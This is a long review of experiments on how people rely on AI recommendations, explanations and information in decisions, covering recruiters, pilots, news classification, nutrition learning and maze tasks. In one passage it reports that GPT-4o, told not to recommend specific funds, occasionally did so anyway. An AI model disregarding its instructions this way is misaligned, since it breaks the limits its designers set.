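In Dell’Acqua’s model, a worker can put effort C into examining a case and be certain of the right answer. If C is 0.1, the worker examines the case only when the AI puts the probability of an answer being right between 10% and 90%. A more precise AI gives more extreme probabilities, so the worker examines fewer cases. The worker makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because they examine every case, or with a perfect AI, because it is always right. Accuracy is lower in between, so improving a weak AI can at first make the results worse. To keep the mathematics simple, Dell’Acqua assumes that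 effort guarantees the right answer. He argues that accuracy would still dip before it rose if effort only made people more accurate.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who judged from job applications whether candidates' mathematical ability was above a threshold. The correct answers came from the candidates' scores on an international skills test. Each recruiter worked either without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and those with an AI knew its accuracy. They practiced on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 that counted. For each AI, the table shows the average of the group without AI plus that AI's estimated effect. It excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

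| Aid | Decisions right | Advice followed | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – | 20 s |
| AI right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 53% | 30 s |
| AI right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 74% | 19 s |
| AI right over 99% of the time | 84.8% | 85% | 19 s |

The paper reports that recruiters with the 85% AI were less accurate than those with the 75% AI. Their shares of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The claim relies on a second preregistered score that accounts for recruiters' confidence, and the evidence from that score is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

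The experiment does not support the popular claim that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. Recruiters with the 85% AI scored slightly higher than unaided recruiters on both measures, though not significantly so. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes the claim from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, along with the claim that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with low-quality AI.

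The evidence on effort is clearer, but it doesn't quite show that recruiters stopped paying attention. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. Those with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer, perhaps because they were comparing its advice with their own view. How often recruiters clicked to open parts of an application did not differ significantly between the two groups.

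By a rough estimate from the table, recruiters with the 85% AI rejected correct advice in about 18% of all cases and accepted wrong advice in about 7%. For recruiters with the 75% AI, the figures were about 23% and 1%. Recruiters with the weaker AI therefore seem to have caught more of its mistakes, as the effort explanation predicts, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. With the 85% AI, underreliance caused more errors than overreliance. If those recruiters had copied every answer, they would have been right about 85% of the time instead of 74%.

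### When the AI is better alone

Whether people can improve on an AI depends on how many of its errors they correct and how many of its right answers they spoil. Let c be the share of its errors that the person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person changes to wrong ones. With r again standing for the AI's reliability, the first section's formula for expected accuracy becomes

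accuracy together = r(1 − s) + (1 − r)c.

The person improves on the AI only if they correct more errors than they introduce, which means (1 − r)c must be larger than rs. Someone who corrects half of the errors of an 80% reliable AI can spoil up to 12.5% of its right answers before they do more harm than good. With a 98% reliable AI, the limit is about 1%. By the rough estimate above, recruiters with the 85% AI corrected about half of its errors, which puts their limit at about 9%, but they spoiled about 22% of its right answers.

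A more accurate AI therefore makes human revision harder to justify on grounds of average accuracy, even if people spot errors as well as before. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports losses in accuracy from human revision in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true after seeing a probability from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the experiment in mid-2024. When GPT-4o was confident, participants who saw its assessment were less accurate than GPT-4o alone. When it was uncertain, their input still helped, so a system that used people for those cases did better than full automation.

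Participants in the experiment showed both problems described above, responding too weakly to the AI and making less effort when it was confident. The reduced effort did little harm, and giving people the AI's exact probability still worked better than giving them a vaguer signal, contrary to the idea that less precise AI helps people more. The weak response had a different cause than in the radiologist study. Participants gave the AI's prediction roughly the right weight but were too confident in their own judgement.

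Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o in the same task. The best design would still send some statements to people, but it would be negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything. They ran no new experiment with people and instead assumed that people would be as accurate after seeing a given probability from the new model as after seeing the same one from GPT-4o. People who know that a model is almost always right might follow it more closely, which would bring their accuracy nearer to the model's but leave more of its errors uncorrected.

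## When the system is wrong, does a recommendation do more harm than information alone?

A wrong recommendation probably does more harm than wrong information from the same AI, but few experiments test this directly. In a direct test, one group gets a recommendation and another gets help from the AI without a recommendation. The averages in the previous section aren't based on this comparison.

### Recommender, analyser and devil's advocate

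Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, had 140 online participants sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. People got about 80% right in a pilot test. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's help, and could then change their answer. For some the AI was right on 90% of the items and for others on 65%, and the researchers told them which. The AI helped in one of three ways:

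- As a recommender, it named a category and highlighted the words that counted for and against it.
- As an analyser, it highlighted words for and against every category and marked two of the three as likely, without choosing between them.
- As a devil's advocate, it highlighted words that counted against the participant's first answer and marked an alternative, even when the model agreed with the participant.

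With the 90%-accurate AI, people were most accurate when it made recommendations. They made fewer mistakes on items the AI had right than people using the analyser or the devil's advocate. With the 65%-accurate AI, people using the recommender made more mistakes on items the AI had wrong than people using the analyser (p < 0.001) or the devil's advocate (p < 0.05). Overall accuracy was highest with the analyser, though not significantly higher than with the recommender.

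Both halves of the lumberjack pattern appear here, but in different groups of people. The 90%-accurate AI made only two mistakes in 20 items, compared with seven for the 65%-accurate AI, so the experiment could hardly have detected greater harm from the AI's mistakes in the 90% group.

The analyser may also have been wrong less often than the recommender. It marked the model's top two choices, and when the first was wrong, the second was probably often right. People with the recommender saw only the wrong category and the evidence about it. Some of the analyser's advantage may therefore come from showing more rather than from withholding a recommendation. The experiment had no separate unaided group, but participants' first answers give a rough baseline. When the 65% AI was wrong, participants whose first answer was right were more likely to end with that answer if they had the analyser or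 the devil's advocate than if they had the recommender. The researchers did not test that difference for significance.

Later work suggests that the best format depends on the task. In three studies, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that both agreement with correct predictions and recovery from wrong ones varied with the task and the kind of help. On law-school admission questions, explanations from a language model produced the most agreement with correct predictions and the most recovery from wrong ones, so a format can increase agreement with correct predictions without doing more harm when the AI is wrong.

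The harm from having any aid is easier to see when a study includes an unaided group. In an experiment on tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that, on questions the AI got wrong, people without AI suggestions made fewer mistakes than people who received them, whether as labels, written reasoning or highlighted text. Given only a wrong label, online participants were wrong about 76% of the time, and experienced tutors were still wrong 66% of the time.

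### Pilots and a crowded airport

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, ran one of the few comparisons with professionals. Thirty-two airline pilots flew a simulator and had to choose an airport when they could not reach their destination. All of them had a table of nearby airports with the weather, runway details, flying time and remaining fuel. Eight pilots had only this table, and the other 24 had one of three AI aids:

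- Recommendations: in an emergency, the system ranked the airports, recommended up to three, and coloured possible problems yellow or red.
- Continuous hints: the system coloured possible problems during normal flight as well as in an emergency, but recommended nothing.
- Both: the system gave hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The researchers designed one of the three scenarios so that the system would fail. Hamburg airport closed, and the system's top recommendation was Hanover, a normal alternative with good ground connections. But other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, and the system did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table. They counted choosing Hanover without considering traffic as overreliance.

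| Aid | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Recommendations did worse than the plain table (p = 0.02, one-tailed). But the trade-off depends on the difference between recommendations and hints, and six against four out of eight could easily be chance (p is about 0.6 on a two-tailed Fisher's exact test). If the true rates were 75% and 50%, a study would need nearly 60 pilots per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing hints alone with hints plus recommendations comes closest to testing the effect of adding a recommendation while keeping the rest of the aid the same, and the count was one lower with recommendations.

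The hints also misled some pilots. Berlin was a good alternative, but its runway was slightly wet, and the system marked this in red. Pilots with the plain table mostly dismissed the runway condition or didn't mention it. Many pilots with an AI aid found the red hard to ignore even though they judged the runway safe. Information automation can therefore steer a choice through what it emphasises, even when it doesn't recommend an option.

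The pilots' spoken reasoning gives some support to the idea that recommendations narrow what people consider. Three of the eight pilots who saw only recommendations ignored them and worked out their own options. Two of those three avoided Hanover because of traffic, and no one else in the group avoided it.

The study found no advantage of recommendations over hints in routine performance. In a scenario where the system's top recommendation was a good one, 30 of the 32 pilots chose the same airport, which left almost no room for better choices. Compared with the plain table, recommendations saved about 85 seconds in that scenario (though the evidence for this is weak, p = 0.07), hints saved about 99 and both together saved about 119. In the Hamburg scenario, which had no time pressure, decision times did not differ significantly.

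The system scored airports with a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, not with machine learning, although the formula had so many criteria that pilots would have struggled to see why one airport scored higher than another. Each pilot also faced only one planned failure, so the result may be due as much to the Hanover scenario as to the use of recommendations.

### Better choices, slightly worse checking

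The pilots' aids differed in several ways, but *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separated recommendations from information more cleanly. In the experiment, 142 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, weighing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. One group saw no extra information. A second saw bar charts of each vehicle's calculated scores, and a third also saw how the system had reached those scores. All participants completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time, and the charts contained calculation errors in both sets of missions.

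Students chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without. Their correct choices were also about a second faster with recommendations. Copying every recommendation would have made them right on 82.5% of missions, so they corrected more errors than they introduced.

After each choice, the students with charts said whether the system's information had been accurate. They were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04) and fits the idea that people examine evidence less closely once they have an answer. But it amounts to about one extra misjudgement in 100 missions, and it doesn't measure how often students followed a wrong recommendation.

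Gegoff and colleagues report accuracy over all missions together, so their results don't show how much wrong recommendations lowered it. Suppose that without recommendations, students would have got 85% of missions right, both where the system's recommendation was right and where it was wrong. An average of 89% with recommendations could then mean 90% accuracy when the recommendation was right and 85% when it was wrong, in which case wrong recommendations did no harm. It could also mean 95% and 61%, in which case wrong recommendations lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points.

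The experiment gives little reason to keep the charts and drop the recommendation. Students with charts alone chose the right vehicle 86% of the time, not significantly more often than students with neither aid. Students with both charts and recommendations chose correctly 91% of the time. However, the system was again a simulated calculator, not a trained model, and students received feedback after every mission. People who never learn which recommendations were wrong may check them less.

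### A lower bar for saying yes

Two groups can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for such a difference using signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people distinguish two kinds of case and how readily they say yes.

Suppose that people have to decide whether a theme is present in a set of words. The hit rate H is the share of real themes they accept, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of false themes they accept. The function Z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.8) is about 0.84. Then

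sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

A higher d′ means that people tell real themes from false ones better. A lower c means that they need less evidence before they say yes, and c is 0 when they are equally likely to make either mistake. Here are two invented people who each judge 100 real and 100 false themes:

| | Real themes accepted | False themes accepted | d′ | c | Accuracy |
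|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 20 | 1.7 | 0 | 80% |
| Ben | 90 | 34 | 1.7 | −0.43 | 78% |

Ana and Ben are equally good at telling real themes from false ones, and almost equally accurate. But Ben misses half as many real themes as Ana and accepts far more false ones, which would matter a great deal if saying yes meant naming a suspect.

Benk and Miller analysed data from 290 people recruited online in the United Kingdom. Participants saw sets of 16 words, some of them decoys, and judged whether a particular theme was present. They did ten trials with feedback and then ten without. The AI's help came from prepared GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. One group had no AI and the other four each had a different kind of help, including a "hypothesis-driven" design that let people explore the evidence and its uncertainty without seeing a recommendation.

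| Help from the AI | Criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Hypothesis-driven, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or sensitivity. All three designs with recommendations lowered the criterion, so people needed less evidence to say yes. People who knew more about the task told themes apart better, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion. The hypothesis-driven design took 48.5 seconds per trial, compared with 28.9 for the plain recommendation. Its users improved most in sensitivity between the two phases, which may mean that people learn more without recommendations.

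The contrast between the plain recommendation and the hypothesis-driven design is weaker than it first appears. Only one differs significantly from the control group, but the two shifts are just 0.10 apart, a difference with a p-value of about 0.1 given standard errors of 0.06 and groups of roughly equal size. The difference between the hypothesis-driven design and the recommendation with an explanation is much clearer.

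It is also doubtful whether the lower criterion did harm. Benk and Miller's baseline estimate for c was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say yes. At that criterion, someone with a d′ of 1.7 accepts about 38% of real themes and 2% of false ones. Lowering c by 0.34 raises those figures to 51% and 5%. That is an improvement for someone who sees real and false themes equally often and considers rejecting a real theme as bad as accepting a false one.

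Most importantly for the trade-off, Benk and Miller do not report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. Equal averages could combine a gain when the advice is right with a loss when it is wrong. With a 70% accurate AI, for example, a gain of 6 percentage points on the cases it gets right would offset a loss of 14 points on the cases it gets wrong.

### How the results compare

The table compares recommendations with help that stops short of one. For the vehicle experiment, it compares missions with and without recommendations.

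| Experiment | Better when the AI was right? | Worse when the AI was wrong? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| News items, 90% accurate AI (2024) | Yes | No clear difference from the analyser, on two errors per person | Routine gain |
| News items, 65% accurate AI (2024) | No clear gain over the analyser | Yes | Larger failure cost |
| Airline pilots (2024) | No | 6 of 8 against 4 of 8, within chance | Neither |
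| Uncrewed vehicles (2025) | Probably, since average accuracy rose | Not reported | Probable routine gain |
| Word puzzles, 70% accurate AI (2026) | Not reported, with no difference on average | Not reported | Neither |

No condition showed both better routine performance and a larger loss when the AI was wrong. This is weak evidence against the trade-off, because only the news and pilot experiments measured performance when the AI was wrong, and only the news AI with 65% accuracy was wrong often enough for a fair test. The more recent experiments are larger, but they report averages, and testing the trade-off requires separate results for when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Researchers have made related comparisons in fact-checking, where the AI gave evidence but no verdict, and in medicine, where *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested 35 clinicians with no AI, AI information,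 and AI information plus recommendations.

### Why a recommendation may act differently

A recommendation often contains less information than the evidence behind it. If people treated it purely as information, they would have no reason to give it more weight than that evidence deserves. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, propose that people also treat a recommendation as a default, and that being wrong hurts more after overruling it. A doctor who overrules it may fear blame or an audit. People may also feel a loss more strongly when they could have avoided it by following the recommendation.

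Take the dermatologist from the first section, for whom missing a melanoma is nine times as bad as a needless removal. If c₁ is the cost of a needless removal and c₂ the cost of a missed melanoma, the cut-off for removing a lesion is

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%.

Now suppose that the program recommends removal, and that missing a melanoma after overruling it carries an extra personal cost Δ of 10. The cut-off becomes

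c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ) = 1 / (1 + 9 + 10) = 5%.

A dermatologist considers all the evidence, including the recommendation, and puts the probability at 7%. If only the patient's outcome mattered, the dermatologist would leave the lesion alone. With the extra penalty, the same dermatologist removes it. The recommendation has changed the decision without changing the final estimate of the risk.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the more people dread overruling a recommendation, the more they follow it, and that their decisions get worse on average or at best stay the same. In one of their examples, a person and a machine each have a private reading between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the outcome is bad if the two readings add up to 1 or more. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the person working alone is wrong 25% of the time. The machine recommends caution when its own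 reading is above 0.5. Someone who treats this recommendation as information overrules it when their own reading is below 0.25, overrules the opposite recommendation when their reading is above 0.75, and is wrong 12.5% of the time. Someone who dreads overruling the machine enough to always follow it is wrong 25% of the time, no better than working alone. In other cases, any recommendation at all can be worse than none.

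The experiments above only partly support this theory. It predicts that a recommendation to say yes lowers the threshold for saying yes, and a recommendation to say no raises it. Benk and Miller report only the overall shift, which could have other causes. Volunteers who sort news items face no audit and little blame, so if the theory is right, recommendations should distort decisions more in a hospital or a court than in an online experiment.

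The pilots' behaviour better fits a different explanation, from Zhang and colleagues, who argue that a recommendation makes people start from an answer and look for reasons to reject it, instead of reasoning forwards from the situation. Most of the pilots who chose Hanover on the system's recommendation never mentioned the traffic, so they seem to have overlooked it rather than been afraid to overrule the system. Protecting people from blame would not solve that problem, but getting them to think before they see the recommendation might.

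In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to support forward reasoning in an investment task with 21 people. One version of the AI recommended funds, and the other commented on the user's written reasons. Comments led to slightly better portfolios, while recommendations took less effort and gave people more new ideas. Investment choices have no single right answer, so the study could not measure what happens when the AI is wrong.

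Showing a number instead of a recommendation doesn't fully remove the default, since a doctor may read a high risk score as an instruction to order a test. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its output, mainly in borderline cases, where the algorithm adds least and the person's own knowledge matters most. Ma and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI should recommend an answer when it is confident and switch to analysis when it is not. Their experiment varied the AI's overall accuracy, not its confidence in each item, so it did not test this switch.

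## Do people learn more from an explanation without a recommendation?

People probably learn more from an explanation when they have to work out the answer themselves. The main evidence comes from experiments published in 2022, in which the AI never made a mistake. Newer experiments suggest that people can also learn from an AI that recommends an answer.

Giving people an explanation without a recommendation is a form of information automation, so if the lumberjack claim is right, people should lose less skill this way than when they get a recommendation. Testing people without the AI after a period of aided work measures return-to-manual performance on a small scale.

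### Learning as a sign of engagement

People who copy an AI's recommendation can score as well as people who read its explanation carefully. Asking them about the same fact later, without the AI, helps to tell the two groups apart, because the careful readers are more likely to have learned it.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, used learning as a measure of engagement. They argue that people pick up knowledge while doing a task only if they think about the information they receive. Existing engagement questionnaires were designed for education and did not suit quick decisions.

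Learning is good evidence that someone processed the explanation. Someone who doesn't learn may have ignored it, but they may also have used it properly and then forgotten it.

### The meal experiments

Participants in Gajos and Mamykina's experiments saw two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient (carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre). Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each of eight facts came up three times: in a pre-test, in a trial that might include AI help, and in a post-test without help.

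For some facts, the help came from a simulated AI. For others, there was no AI, and participants found out whether they were right after answering, either with a short explanation or without one (minimal feedback).

The researchers measured improvement as normalised change:

c = (after − before) / (1 − before) if the score rose

c = (after − before) / before if the score fell

c = 0 if the score stayed the same.

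Here "before" is the share of pre-test questions a person got right. "After" is the share they got right in the second round (for the immediate benefit) or in the post-test (for learning). Someone who goes from 40% to 70% scores 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is half of the possible improvement.

Participants averaged only two or three facts per condition, so luck affects the scores. Someone who answers 70% of questions correctly and learns nothing would still score about 0.08 on average with two questions before and two after, because the formula weights rises and falls differently. The right baseline for the scores is therefore minimal feedback, not zero.

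| AI help | People | Immediate benefit | Learning | Learning from minimal feedback | Learning from feedback with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of AI help immediately improved decisions compared with minimal feedback, for which the figure was 0.11 to 0.17. Only the explanation without a recommendation also taught people significantly more than minimal feedback did. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the experiment with new participants (the paper gives their number as both 270 and 300) and found the same significant differences.

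They had taken the idea from research on navigation aids. Dey, Karahalios and Fu compared two maps that marked people's location, one of which also had arrows showing where to turn. People found their way equally well with both maps, but those without arrows learned more about their surroundings.

None of the meal experiments compared an explanation alone with the same explanation plus a recommendation, so the comparison relies on a shared baseline of minimal feedback. Explanation alone beat that baseline by 0.204, and recommendation with explanation beat it by 0.017. Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid workers. But the repeat of the third experiment used only volunteers, so recruitment is unlikely to explain the difference. The screen design also differed, with green arrows pointing to the explanation when it appeared alone and to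 the recommended answer otherwise.

In the second experiment, people learned little when they answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation. The same people learned much more about other facts when they answered first and then got feedback with an explanation, even though the feedback also revealed the right answer. So the results don't show that learning the answer stops people from thinking about the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina suggest the difference may arise because people pay more attention to feedback on their performance than to optional advice, or because they trust a human source more than an AI.

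The AI in these experiments was always right, although participants were warned that it might not be. This is the most important limitation for the trade-off, because the experiments provide no evidence on how much performance suffers when the AI is wrong. They also tested people without special expertise and measured learning within a single short session.

The explanation alone also benefited some people more than others. People high in need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, had a learning score of 0.388 in this condition, against 0.255 for people low in it (p = 0.02). The two groups did not differ significantly in either condition without AI. An aid that depends on people working out the answer may therefore help people less if they don't enjoy effortful thinking.

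### Learning from a recommendation

People can learn more from a recommendation when its explanation compares it with what they would probably have chosen. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had people choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For Natalie, a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI recommended pilates. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, while a contrastive one described how pilates improves flexibility more than resistance training, which many people would have chosen.

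The researchers predicted the popular choice with a model trained on other people's answers. They also tested contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise and with the participant's own first answer. Each of the 628 participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with their assigned help, then five more alone. The simulated AI was right on 71.4% of the tasks.

| Help | Right answers afterwards, adjusted for pre-test | Wrong recommendations followed |
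|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Recommendation with ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted popular choice | 47% | 58% |

People learned more from the explanation that drew a contrast with the popular choice than from the ordinary explanation (p = 0.02), though the difference was less than half a question out of five. The two groups were about equally accurate while using the AI. All four groups with AI received a recommendation, so they had the same degree of automation and differed only in the explanation or its timing.

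The ordinary explanation may have taught people something too. Its estimated advantage over no AI was positive, but not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. But the researchers removed people who scored below 20% only from the groups with AI, which could make those groups look better than the group without it. This affects the comparison between explanations less.

Greater learning did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, people with AI chose the best exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI on the same tasks. Explanations that contrasted the recommendation with the popular choice could hardly have helped in those cases, because the AI recommended the most popular wrong answer and the explanation compared it with another wrong answer.

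Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in learning by need for cognition. However, people who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence that contradicts their beliefs, learned more from the contrast with the popular choice (52% versus 42%). This was one of several subgroup comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated.

Novices may learn even from an AI that gives no explanation. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, some novices trained with an AI that marked a nodule's location and gave its probability of malignancy. They later did better on unaided cases than novices who had trained without AI, but they benefited less than those whose AI also described diagnostic features. Seeing many scans with good probability estimates can teach people to recognise a pattern. The meal experiments gave participants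 only one aided question per fact, so they had much less chance to learn this way.

### Comments on a person's own plan

An AI can also explain what is missing from someone's reasoning. In the investment study by Reicherts and colleagues, an assistant called ExtendAI did this by commenting on participants' plans, while a second assistant, RecommendAI, suggested funds. Both used GPT-4o. Each participant built a portfolio alone, then revised it once with each assistant, in random order.

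| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 min | 17.5 min |
| Felt confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Preferred this assistant | 11 people | 10 people |

With ExtendAI, the portfolios' balance improved slightly more across countries and slightly less across industries. The researchers ran no significance tests because they considered the study exploratory. Participants spent an average of 8.4 minutes writing their plans for ExtendAI, which accounts for nearly all the extra time. Writing a plan may help people invest better even if no AI comments on it.

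Zhang and Reicherts (2025) argue in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* that ExtendAI helped people understand how to improve their plans, because participants using it spread their investments slightly better with fewer trades. But the study did not test whether participants could build a better portfolio alone afterwards, so it provides no direct evidence of learning.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians learn from AI feedback on their own decisions. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the AI's first check of a visit found fewer serious problems over time, which suggests that clinicians were avoiding common mistakes before any alert appeared. The AI itself rated how serious the problems were, so the decline may partly reflect clinicians learning what triggered its alerts.

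Help can also improve people's judgments at the time without building lasting skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that people judged information more accurately while talking to an AI, but over four weeks they got worse at judging new items without it.

### When an explanation gives the answer away

The sentence "Avocados are a significant source of fat" doesn't name either meal, but if only one of them contains avocado, people can easily infer the answer. The sentence still counts as information under the copying test from the first section, because repeating it would not answer the question. But the AI has already selected the fact that determines the answer, which may be why people did so well without a recommendation.

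How much an explanation reveals about the recommendation depends partly on the number of options. When there are two, a reason for choosing one is usually a reason against the other. With 20 possible treatments, a single fact about the patient might rule out five, leaving the doctor to choose among the rest. Gajos and Mamykina point out that a designer would then have to predict which treatments the doctor was considering to give a useful comparison. The analyser that Ma and colleagues tested on news items revealed less because it showed evidence on every category.

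Language models can also make recommendations when told not to. Reicherts and colleagues instructed GPT-4o not to recommend specific funds in its comments, but in a pilot study it occasionally did. Some users would have welcomed recommendations; one participant found the comments unhelpful because they gave no indication of what to do instead.

Researchers can measure how much an explanation reveals by asking people to predict the AI's answer from it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted line graphs into two classes. The part of each graph that the AI had supposedly used was highlighted. Participants practised on 20 graphs, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more. Even when the highlighting was fully correct, only some participants predicted well above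 chance, so highlighting can leave people unable to infer the AI's answer. The learning gains in the meal experiments, where a sentence about avocados almost gave away the answer, may not carry over to explanations that are harder to use.

### When the explanation is wrong

If people learn from correct explanations, they may also learn from false ones. If an AI falsely claims that soybeans contain little protein, someone who copies its recommendation gets one question wrong, but someone who works through the explanation may also misjudge every later meal with soybeans. Removing the recommendation could therefore make a mistake last longer, even if it makes people think harder.

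Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues that supports part of this concern. People classified architectural styles with help from an AI that gave written explanations. Incorrect explanations made them perform worse both with the AI and on their own afterwards. The experiment does not show whether withholding a recommendation makes this harm larger or smaller.

Baer and colleagues tested explanations without a recommendation. The explanations highlighted part of a graph, and the highlighting overlapped with the part the AI had used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. People predicted the AI's answers less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the result for 85% was inconclusive. People's ratings of their own understanding were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, so they may not notice when a poor explanation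 has misled them.

However, the experiment measured whether people could predict the AI's answers, not whether they made correct decisions. Someone who understands from an accurate explanation why an AI reached a wrong answer might spot the mistake or adopt it. In an email-sorting experiment in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), seeing the features behind a wrong label raised accuracy from 55% to 68%, but everyone who saw the features also saw the label. To measure how much explanations alone harm decisions when they are false, researchers would have to give people false explanations both with and without a recommendation.

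## Do explanations help people notice a wrong recommendation?

Explanations help people notice a wrong recommendation when they make the mistake easy to see. Most don't do this, and some make people more likely to follow wrong advice.

Explanations are meant to draw people back to evidence they might stop following once they have a recommendation. If this works, people would still benefit from the recommendation in routine cases but would be harmed less when it is wrong, with no change in the degree of automation.

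To test whether explanations help, researchers give one group a recommendation and another group the same recommendation with reasons. When the recommendation is wrong, the difference in accuracy between the groups is also the difference in how far the wrong advice lowers their accuracy below that of unaided people. This holds even if the experiment had no unaided group, because both groups would be compared with the same baseline.

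### Reviews and law-school questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies where explanations had seemed to improve decisions, the AI was much more accurate than people. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would therefore have raised their scores.

They therefore chose items on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 law-school admission questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions, compared with 85% to 87% and 67% for unaided people in pilot tests. Some workers worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. Each of these conditions had about 100 people per task. The explanation highlighted influential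 words in the reviews, while for law-school questions it was an argument of one or two sentences.

On beer reviews, showing people the AI's recommendation and confidence raised accuracy from 82% to 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. When highlights for the recommended answer were added, accuracy was 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

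That average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law-school questions, people who saw reasons for the recommended answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. On book reviews, the explanation improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews obvious and may have come to rely on it less, since they learned after each review whether they had been right.

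The explanations for the law-school questions gave people little chance of spotting a mistake, because the arguments for wrong recommendations were as polished as those for right ones. The researchers took the reasons for correct answers from a test-preparation book, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same style.

Bansal and colleagues also tried an approach similar to the one Ma and colleagues later proposed. The AI explained only its top answer when it was confident and its top two when it was not. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure. But doubting the AI doesn't help much if people can't work out the right answer themselves, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

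### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort against the benefit when deciding whether to check an AI. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if checking it takes clearly less effort than solving the task.

They tested the idea in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people in pilot tests were (83.5%). Easy mazes were 10 squares wide, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

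The table gives the main results. The last column treats the paper's estimates as log-odds, which their size suggests, and converts them into odds.

| Comparison | Odds of following a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|
| Medium instead of easy maze, no explanation | About 50 times higher |
| Highlighted path instead of none, easy or medium maze | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path instead of none, hard maze | About 6 times lower |
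| Highlighted path instead of written directions, medium or hard maze | About 5 times lower |
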